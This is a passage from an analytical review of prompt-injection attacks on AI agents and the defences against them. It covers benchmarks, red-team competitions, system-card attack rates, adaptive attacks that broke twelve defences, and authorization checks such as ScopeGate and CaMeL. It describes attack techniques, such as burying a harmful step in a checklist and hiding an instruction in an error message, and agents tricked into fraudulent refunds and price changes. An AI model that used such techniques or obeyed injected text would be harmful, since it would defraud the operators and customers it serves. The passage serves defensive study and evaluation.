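An attacker can also develop a ticket on a model of their own, where the shop sees none of the failures. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks remain effective against different models, so the ticket may still work on the shop's model. Limiting the number of tickets per customer wouldn't restrict this practice.

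Allowing an attacker more turns can change which model looks safest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models, which compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker rephrased and escalated after a refusal. The success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% against Claude models. The attackers were users talking to the model directly, so these rates don't apply to attacks through text in a tool's output.

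Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in longer conversations than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all the models, about 8%. An attacker with several turns could always start with the best single prompt, so multi-turn attacks should succeed at least as often. The two sets of attacks must therefore have differed in more than length, and some of the change for the other models may also come from differences in content.

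### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Current practice largely follows two benchmarks from 2024. InjecAgent, by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, tests whether instructions injected into tool outputs lead an agent to take harmful actions or leak private data. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, gives an agent ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and places injections in the data it reads while doing them.

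AgentDojo measures usefulness as well as safety. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share it completes when an injection is present. AgentDojo measures attack success rate separately because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's.

Interpreting a result requires attack success rate, benign utility and utility under attack. An agent that stopped work whenever it read outside text would have an attack success rate of zero, but its utility would be low because it couldn't answer a single ticket. A weak model can also look safe because it makes too many mistakes to complete the attacker's tool call, and low benign utility is a sign of this. An attacker may fail to get a refund but confuse the agent so badly that the customer never receives an answer. Only utility under attack captures that failure.

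Wang and colleagues, who built the AdapTools attack, criticize these benchmarks because people wrote most of the cases by hand and most of the experiments used fixed attacks on models that don't reason before acting. They suspect that even AdapTools did worse on InjecAgent than on their own newer dataset because newer models have learned to resist these published attacks.

### LivePI

LivePI, published in May 2026, replaces the simulated environment with a working one. Zhao and colleagues installed OpenClaw, an agent program that can use a person's email, chats and files, on a rented server. They gave it a browser, test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a folder of simulated private data, and a wallet holding a limited amount of real cryptocurrency.

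The attacks had five possible goals:

- to find wallet details and email them out
- to turn off the firewall and automatic security updates
- to download and run the attacker's script
- to send a summary of private emails to an outsider
- to transfer cryptocurrency

Zhao and colleagues wrote ten text templates. One puts the harmful step last in an ordinary checklist, and another includes a series of made-up approvals. The researchers created 150 cases by using every template with every goal in an email, a local document and a page on Gist, a site for sharing text and code. Another 15 cases were direct messages in group chats, one for each goal on each of three services. The last four cases used code repositories with harmful behaviour in the code itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 judged each trial, and where a goal had a concrete effect, the researchers also checked the outgoing mail, transaction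 records or changed settings.

The attack success rates without the added defence were as follows:

| Where the attack was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
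| Gist pages | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Group chats were the weakest point because the harness, OpenClaw, gave messages from any group member the user role, while it marked tool outputs as tool results. A stranger's request for a money transfer therefore reached the model with the same label as a request from the agent's owner. The attacks worked even when the sender had never paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately. The 100% in this row is a poor measure of how well the five models recognize injections, since the harness had removed the main sign that the text came from an outsider.

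The overall failure rate depends heavily on how many cases each channel has. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 15 of them in group chats. Without the group chats, its failure rate would be 3 in 154, or about 2%. Weighting all seven channels equally, with each of the three chat services as its own channel, would give a rate of about 50%. OpenClaw's failure rate in real use would depend instead on how often its owner uses each channel and who can write there.

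The repository results are also uncertain, because four successes in four trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40% at the 95% confidence level. LivePI has no repeated runs, so the table can't show how much chance affected the other rows. Each attack was fixed in advance, and an attacker who could revise an email after a failure might do better than the 2–20% in the email row.

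Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for suspicious text and a permission check that could allow a call, block it or send it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack reached its goal, but the researchers counted calls sent to review as stopped, which assumes that the reviewer would refuse them. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the check sent 8 of 899 calls to review and blocked one. The researchers also wrote seven of the rules to protect the resources that these attacks targeted, and they reran the attacks unchanged. They present the result as specific to LivePI and do not claim general protection.

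### AdapTools

AdapTools, published in February 2026, focuses more on the attack and less on the environment. Its dataset, IPI-3k, contains 3,691 records of agents doing harmless multi-step tasks, along with 277 attack tools that could leak data, lose money or damage a system. In each trial, the attacker adds hostile text to the content an outside service returned, and the attack succeeds if the agent then uses the tool the attacker chose. This standard is looser than LivePI's because the agent doesn't have to send money to a particular account.

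In this attack, a language model writes the hostile text. If an attempt fails, another model studies the agent's reasoning to find out why it refused. The attacker then revises the approach, for up to five rounds by default, and saves approaches that work. Similar approaches are merged into general strategies for use on other tasks.

The second part chooses a tool that fits the user's task. From the harmless records, it estimates how often tool *j* follows tool *i*:

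P(*j* | *i*) = count(*i* → *j*) / Σₖ count(*i* → *k*)

The attack uses the agent's latest tool call to predict the next ordinary call, then picks the attack tool most similar to that prediction. During a coffee delivery, for example, transferring money looks more natural than deleting a file. The attacker must be able to see the latest call, which the operator of a hostile MCP server could do but someone who only publishes text on a web page couldn't.

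Wang and colleagues tested six models. For comparison they used AutoHijacker, an earlier automated attack that they had to rebuild because its code wasn't public. The last two columns show AdapTools against two detectors, MELON and Pi-Detector:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under AdapTools | AutoHijacker success | AdapTools success | With MELON | With Pi-Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
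| GPT-4.1 | 66.0% | 44.8% | 12.0% | 26.1% | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0% | 36.8% | 9.3% | 20.3% | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.0% | 17.3% | 22.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.0% | 32.6% | 29.6% | 60.6% | 33.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 15.2% | 37.6% | 44.4% | 23.0% | 26.7% |
| Mistral 8B | 36.0% | 6.7% | 47.4% | 69.3% | 36.4% | 41.3% |

AdapTools beat AutoHijacker on every model. The paper's main claim, a 2.13-fold improvement, matches the average for the three commercial models when the defended trials are included. Without defences, the improvement ranges from about 1.2-fold on Llama to 2.2-fold on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The two detectors roughly halved AdapTools's success rate, though Wang and colleagues don't describe redesigning the attack against either one.

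Attacks can reduce an agent's utility even when they fail, and attack success rates don't measure that loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.0% of tasks without attacks and 17.3% under attack, a drop of 43.7 percentage points, but only 35.4% of attacks succeeded. Even if every successful attack had ruined a task the agent would otherwise have completed, failed attacks would still account for about eight points of the drop.

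Knowing the latest call helped the attacker somewhat. Without the tool-selection step, the success rate fell from 26.1% to 21.4% on GPT-4.1 and from 60.6% to 52.7% on Qwen3-8B. The lower figures better indicate what an outsider such as the shop's customer could do, although even that attacker had help from the reasoning of agents that had refused earlier attempts.

It's less clear how much the attacker gained by learning from failures. While Wang and colleagues were building their collection of strategies, the attacker's success rate rose from about 35% after one round to over 80% with more rounds. But five independent tries, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so repetition alone could explain a rise of that size. A fair test would give an attacker that doesn't learn the same number of tries.

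Wang and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen3-8B safer against an older fixed attack, which succeeded 19.4% of the time with reasoning on and 26.1% with it off. In MCPTox, however, reasoning made the same model much more vulnerable. The attacks are worded differently, and the older one puts hostile text in a tool's output, while MCPTox puts it in a tool's description. Reasoning may help a model notice that a new request is unrelated to its task, but also make it follow a rule more carefully when the rule seems to belong to its tools. Neither study tests this explanation.

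### Public competitions

People can invent attacks that a fixed benchmark doesn't contain. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a Gray Swan competition hosted by the UK AI Security Institute. The Decoder reports that more than 62,000 attacks succeeded, about 3.4%, and that every agent failed at least once. A summary of Zou's talk gives a "100% attack success rate" for what is apparently the same competition. Both figures can be right, because the 3.4% is a share of attempts and the 100% is a share of agents. With so many attempts, almost any agent with a weakness would fail at least once, so the 100% doesn't help distinguish strong agents from weak ones.

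The competition led to a private benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART), which developers have used in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Its attacks included more than indirect injection.

The later Arena concentrated on indirect injection. Gray Swan designed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that every model failed at least once. The test was adaptive because participants could change their approach after each failure. But they also chose where to focus their effort, so a model may look worse because it attracted more skilled attackers.

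OpenAI later used an internal copy of the Arena to compare people with GPT-Red, a model that it trains to attack other models. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. These figures are shares of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, so they are not comparable with the 2025 figure of 3.4%, which is a share of attempts. The results suggest that a model that withstands human testing may still be vulnerable to an automated attacker.

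### Results in system cards

The most useful comparison between developers comes from a newer Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these success rates for attackers with up to 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
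| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, which summarizes another outlet's article, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 stored attacks, and it replaced ART because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score there. If so, the attacks didn't adapt to the models in the table. The 2.0% for Opus 5 can't be compared with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten tries, because the older figure predates the change of benchmark.

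Anthropic also tests Claude in particular kinds of software, and the results vary widely. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without safeguards, which are protections the developer adds around the model. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The rate with safeguards is closer to what a customer of the finished product would face.

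VentureBeat reports that single attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. These figures don't show that Opus 4.8 is less safe at coding than Opus 4.6, which had a rate of 0%, because the newer test used Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, and the environments may have differed. Professional red-teamers also attacked Opus 4.8 in a browser, using 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. VentureBeat's headline figure for that test is 31% before safeguards.

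The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0% across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The test used Anthropic's own software, so part of the drop from 31% may come from the safeguards and not the model. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are a fair sample, but a determined attacker can search for the one page design that works.

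OpenAI relies more on GPT-Red, which sends an attack, reads the response and tries again, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). It trains alongside models that earn rewards for resisting it and finishing their tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly less often against two related models. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time.

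OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had scored almost perfectly on them.

The improvement is large, but OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the test may resemble the training. For jailbreaks, OpenAI checked this by including attackers that it hadn't used in training, and it reported how often the model resisted every attempt within a given budget. Its injection figure is only an average over single queries. If attempts were independent, 0.21% per query would give an attacker about a 19% chance of success in 100 attempts, but the average doesn't show whether the real chance is higher or lower.

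An average success rate can also be much lower than the rate of the strongest attack, and a real attacker would use the best method available. Help Net Security describes a method called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The article puts its rate on GPT-5.6 Sol at "below a tenth", which could still be many times the 0.05% average for direct attacks.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside a benchmark. It practised in simulation and then attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut one item's price to $0.50, list an expensive new item at that price and cancel another customer's order. This is a single case, but changing prices and cancelling an order are much closer to harm than proposing a tool call.

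The best available figures for Google's current models come from Gray Swan. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan funds these public evaluations itself, so they are more independent than a developer's own model card.

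### Which rates can be compared

The main results differ in almost every condition that affects the rate:

| Result | Attacker | Budget | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark: 2.0% | Stored attacks | 15 attempts | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5, browser: 0% | Not stated | Not stated | On |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding: 7.03% and 2.09% | Adaptive program | 1 attempt | Off and on |
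| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface: 78.6% and 57.1% | Not stated | 200 attempts | Off and on |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect attacks: 0.21% | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker: 2.3% | Not stated | 15 attacks | Not stated |

The success rates of indirect attacks on two recent models, 0.21% for Astra and 2.0% for Opus 5, are not directly comparable because the first is an average over single queries and the second allows 15 attempts. Opus 5's rate for one attempt was 0.2%, almost the same as Astra's, but the attacks were different, so the similarity is little evidence that the models are equally resistant. The test also made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate was 3.77% per query in OpenAI's test and 20.0% within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's.

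The Gemini and Claude figures may not be directly comparable, even though both come from Gray Swan and allow 15 tries. The tracker ranks Gemini 4 Argon first at 2.3%, but Opus 5 had already scored 2.0% in Anthropic's card, so either the tracker didn't include Opus 5 or the conditions had changed. Within the tracker, the difference between 2.3% and 94.3% is far too large to be sampling error, but the difference between 2.3% and 2.5% could easily be, so the shop shouldn't choose a model because of it.

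## What defences stop and what they miss

Even a very resistant model may eventually propose a bad refund if an attacker can send enough tickets. The shop can add two kinds of defence. Some act on the model or the text it reads, so that the model proposes fewer bad calls. Others check each call after the model proposes it.

### Training, marking and detection

One defence is to train a model to rank instructions by their source. SecAlign, one such method, uses training inputs that contain an injection. Each input comes with one response that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and the model learns to prefer the first. This training adds almost nothing to the cost of running the agent, but it requires access to the model's weights, which the shop probably doesn't have.

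Spotlighting marks outside text, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026), spotlighting's developers reported that it cut attack success on GPT models from over 50% to under 2% against a fixed set of attacks. A simpler method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

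Detectors look for injections and usually stop the task when they find one. Many are small classifiers trained on harmless and hostile text. MELON, one of the detectors in the AdapTools tests, instead runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as a request for a summary. If the agent proposes the same refund both times, the ticket probably caused it.

These methods can make an agent less useful. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks an agent completed with different defences. It completed 85% with no defence, 82.5% with MELON, 62.5% with spotlighting and 40% with a DeBERTa classifier. Spotlighting doesn't always lower the completion rate this much. The larger of the two models that Aljumaily and colleagues tested completed 99% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 100% with spotlighting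 and a warning in the prompt.

### Adaptive attacks on 12 defences

Most of the low attack success rates for these methods were measured with fixed attacks, which aren't adapted to the defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of eight defences and got past them more than half the time (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same to 12 defences with more effort (*The Attacker Moves Second*).

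Their automated attacks repeatedly propose a text, score the target's response and use the score to improve the next text. One version trains a language model to write the attacks, and another has a model vary the most promising ones. A third uses the target model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect its output. The researchers chose the version that seemed most likely to beat each defence. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants.

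Ten of the defences deal mainly with prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or hostile | Over 90% each |
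| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or hostile | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, deal mainly with jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. By contrast, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign.

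Many of the successful injections presented the harmful action as a step that the user's task required. Repeating the user's request does little to stop these, because the model still treats the action as part of that request. The attack on MELON told the model to ignore the harmful instruction if it had been asked only for a summary, so the second run showed no sign of the attack.

The results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defence works, but they don't measure how likely a single hostile ticket is to succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their program had access to each classifier's confidence scores. A customer who sends tickets to the shop gets much less feedback, though they could practise on a copy of the same defence. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it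 is the best of the classifiers.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

### Protection and its price

Nasr and colleagues measured how far a determined attacker could get. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, published in November, asked what each defence costs when the attacks are ordinary templates. They ran most of the defences on the same model, GPT-4o, with attacks from three benchmarks, and used 97 AgentDojo tasks to measure usefulness. The last two columns compare each defence with the undefended agent:

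| Defence | Average attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 80.4% | 1× | 1× |
| LlamaFirewall (a model looks for injections) | 9.1% | 77.3% | 2.0× | 2.8× |
| Tool Filter (removes tools the task doesn't need) | 4.6% | 70.1% | 0.7× | 0.9× |
| MELON | 2.7% | 72.1% | 6.7× | 2.8× |
| Task Shield (models compare each call with the task) | 0.4% | 83.5% | 62.5× | 3.5× |
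| IsolateGPT (plans first, then runs steps separately) | 0.1% | 37.1% | 0.5× | 2.7× |
| CaMeL (separates the plan from outside data) | 4.8% | 59.8% | 0.6× | 3.5× |
| Progent, rules written by people | 0.0% | 72.2% | 1.0× | 0.8× |
| Progent, rules written by a model | 4.6% | 77.3% | 1.1× | 3.3× |

Progent got a perfect score, but the people who wrote its rules already knew a lot about the tests. Task Shield kept the agent useful despite many false alarms, because it responds to a suspicious call by steering the agent back to the task. Most detectors would stop the agent instead. Task Shield's approach took more than sixty times as many tokens.

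Ji and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed at particular weaknesses. One led the agent to misuse the tools that the user's task already required, which raised the success rate against CaMeL from 0.95% to 1.90% and against LlamaFirewall from 0.84% to 3.37%. Another gave different instructions to the agent and to the models that check it, which raised the success rate against MELON from 0.95% to 4.53%. Nasr and colleagues reached a far higher rate against MELON, 95%, probably because their program could keep improving its attack, though they also ran MELON on a different model, which may explain part of the difference.

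AgentVisor, proposed by Ying and colleagues, also uses a second model as a checker. The checker receives only the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier steps, not the raw ticket. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If the call fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise it. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and the agent's usefulness fell by 1.45% on average. But the attacks were all written by hand in advance, and the harness runs the revised call without checking it again.

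### The dispute over full mitigation

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director there. He argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no equivalent of the parameterized query. In his view, training, marking and detection are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't have. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends that developers limit what it can do with safeguards that don't rely on a language model.

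Developers have good evidence that training helps. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, Meta SecAlign cut the average attack success rate on a small Llama model from 45.9% to 11.8%, and the model completed as many ordinary tasks as before. The success rate of indirect attacks on OpenAI's models also fell, to 0.21% on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained against an automated attacker.

These results are compatible with David C's main claim. He accepts that such methods make attacks less likely, and a low measured rate can't rule out a remaining successful attack. But his argument doesn't show that the rate must stay high, because a model can learn a distinction that its architecture doesn't enforce. The probes described at the start suggest that current models have partly learned this one.

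The two sides disagree about what the shop can safely let the agent do when few attacks succeed. The shop might take OpenAI's figure as a reason to let the model decide on refunds by itself. David C would want the shop to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can call, and then ask whether it could tolerate the damage. If the shop received 10,000 hostile tickets a year and 0.21% of them worked, it would pay 21 fraudulent refunds. It could probably afford that at £48 each, but not if each successful attack exposed the whole customer database.

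Nasr and colleagues' result for Meta SecAlign supports his caution, since training that held attackers to a 2% success rate on fixed attacks failed against 96% of adaptive ones. They blame training on a fixed set of attacks, and add that image classifiers have become meaningfully more robust when developers generated new attacks during training, at least against attacks of the same kind. OpenAI's method is closer to this, so Astra would not necessarily fail as badly. A search by outsiders with a large budget would still be a harder test than the single queries behind its 0.21% figure.

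### Default checks in three agent frameworks

If a model sometimes proposes a bad call, the harness's response matters a great deal. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, examined the public code of three popular packages in the June 2026 preprint *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. Two of them, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are libraries for building agents. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, connects agents to the payments company Stripe.

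The audit asked whether each package, with its default settings, checks the actual argument values against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call unless the policy allows it. None of the three does:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right format, and run it. Developers can add a step for human approval, but it is off by default.
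- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments.
- Stripe's toolkit lets a developer list the permitted actions and restrict the key that the agent uses. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other values that the model supplies.

All three therefore have capability gating but no per-call authorization. A format check can't replace that authorization, because a thief's account number has the same format as a customer's. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that the packages are flawed, since they leave authorization to the agent's developer. He couldn't see what checks, if any, Stripe's servers run after the toolkit sends a request.

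He summarizes a companion test of 27 models to show why the missing check matters. The hostile text presented an unauthorized action as necessary for the user's task, and the test recorded how often each model attempted it. The average rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. GPT-4o-mini attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The difference matters to the shop, which might well choose a cheap model for a busy support queue.

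Rates varied widely around the averages, and some flagship models also had high rates. The preprint gives no confidence interval for the difference between the averages. The rates count attempts in a sandbox, so they don't measure completed thefts.

Wording made a large difference in a separate comparison. Presenting a crude demand as part of the task raised its success rate from 2.7% to 45.9% on Mistral Large and from 28.3% to 100% on GLM-4.7. But on Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the rate fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish. Mellafe Zuvic wrote all the cases for this comparison and used a single route to deliver the hostile text.

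### ScopeGate on the refund call

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and the tools and contains no language model. In his demonstration, a compromised model requests a tool call that would change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code executes the call in a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate refuses it.

The refund from ticket 318 would go through the same stages. Suppose that when a staff member opens the ticket, the shop's software loads a policy from its payment records. The policy allows issue_refund only for order 5521, only to the account that paid, and only up to £48. The model then proposes refunding £48 for order 5521 to the account ending 3306, which appears only in the customer's message.

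1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for issue_refund in the policy and finds it, so the call continues.
2. **Authorization.** It compares the restricted arguments with their lists of permitted values. Order 5521 is on its list, but the account ending 3306 isn't, so ScopeGate denies the call and no money moves.

If the model had named the account that paid, the call would have gone on:

3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the limit. £48 passes.
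4. **Idempotency.** The harness must have supplied a key, an identifier that helps a payment service recognize a repeated request. If the key is missing, ScopeGate denies the call.
5. **Default deny.** The refund runs only if it has passed every stage. An error in the check also counts as a denial.

The protection depends on where the lists come from. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed during a conversation. Otherwise an injection that changed the account in the call could also change the list.

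The lists also have to be narrow, because ScopeGate's published procedure checks each argument separately. If the shop used one permanent list of all its customers' accounts, a thief who was also a customer could redirect someone else's refund to their own account, and the call would pass. The procedure also doesn't keep a running total, so the shop would need another rule to limit the sum of many small refunds.

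ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls in a fixed set of attempts to bypass it, which included misspelled tool names and strange amounts. Writing these tests revealed that an earlier version had wrongly accepted a special "not a number" value as an amount. Mellafe Zuvic then had a model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model why each call had failed. The model made 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 harmless ones. None of the unauthorized calls got through.

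Zero successes in 29 attempts doesn't rule out a true success rate of about 10%, which would still produce this result 5% of the time if the attempts were independent. They weren't independent, because one model generated each attempt after learning why the last had failed. The procedure itself gives better reason for confidence, because it is short and anyone can inspect it and see that it refuses an account not on the list. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of 10 ordinary calls, but by the same calculation its true rate of false refusals could be as high as 26%.

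### Separating control flow from data flow

ScopeGate lets the model read anything and checks the resulting calls. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, also limits what outside text can influence before a call is generated. It uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request, but not the tools' outputs, and writes a short program. The quarantined model reads outside text and can't call tools.

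If a staff member asks for a refund to the customer who wrote ticket 318, the planning model might write:

```
ticket = read_ticket(318)
order = lookup_order(ticket.order)
issue_refund(order.number, order.price, order.paying_account)
```

The program fixes the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order. An instruction in the ticket can't add a call, because no model chooses the next tool after reading the ticket. The data flow is the values that pass from one line to the next.

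Fixing the control flow alone doesn't protect the data. Suppose the planning model had decided to use whatever account the customer asked for. The program would send the message to the quarantined model, which would return the account ending 3306. To catch this, the software that runs the program records the source of every value and checks it against a policy before each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, gives a changed recipient address as an example of what this check can block.

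The usual objection to CaMeL is that it makes an agent less capable. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, its designers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Ji and colleagues found a larger drop, from 80.4% to 59.8%, and from 70% to 25% on travel tasks. They explain that booking a trip often requires an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, which CaMeL doesn't allow. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, calls the loss of capability comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

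Ji and colleagues turned off the parts of CaMeL that require manual configuration, so their 4.8% attack success rate may overstate how often attacks would beat the full system. But they also found a way for outside text to get past the separation and reach the planning model. In one test, the program tried to convert a restaurant review into a number and failed. The error message, which contained the review's text and a hidden instruction within it, went back to the planning model so that it could correct the program. The model followed the instruction and added a booking at the attacker's hotel. Programmers can close this route by removing outside text from error messages, but they have to notice it first.

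### Taint tracking and human approval

CaMeL's record of sources is a form of taint tracking, which marks data from an untrusted source and anything derived from it. A system can then refuse a tool call that contains marked data, or ask a person to approve it.

Aljumaily and colleagues studied such layers together with checks like ScopeGate's. They wrote 13 tasks and tested two small open models, each with 156 attacks per defence. An allow-list is capability gating for one task, and the task-bound check permits only the calls and values that the user's request needs:

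| Check outside the model | Attacks that worked, smaller model | Attacks that worked, larger model | Ordinary tasks completed, smaller model | Ordinary tasks completed, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Tool allow-list | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-bound check | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |

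The task-bound check barely reduced usefulness. It even helped the smaller model, which often made unauthorized calls without any attack. But the researchers used the same rules to decide which calls were authorized, so the low attack rate partly results from the test's design. A real shop would sometimes get the rules wrong.

Simple and hardened checks look equally good in the table because the attackers didn't disguise their arguments. The researchers separately listed 33 harmful calls with variations such as misleading web addresses. The simple checks would have allowed 18 of them, the hardened checks 6, and the task-bound check 1.

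The researchers tested human approval and taint tracking only in a simulation, with invented rates for how often a reviewer misses a bad call and how quickly reviewers tire. Against a model that always obeys the attacker, the task-bound check alone allowed an average harm of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 10. This fell to 0.26 when a person also reviewed calls with side effects from any session that had read untrusted text. The reviewer received 0.57 requests per ordinary task. Reviewing only the most dangerous tools did not reduce harm further, because the check had already blocked the dangerous calls.

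Human approval performed badly when no other check backed it up. The compromised model kept sending requests until one got through, and it carried out a severe action in every simulated attack. Even a reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests, independently each time, has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of approving at least one out of 20.

Limiting requests to one per task, with automatic refusal after that, reduced severe actions from 100% to 17.3%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. The exact figures are unreliable, but the effect of repeated requests doesn't depend on them.

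### The Rule of Two

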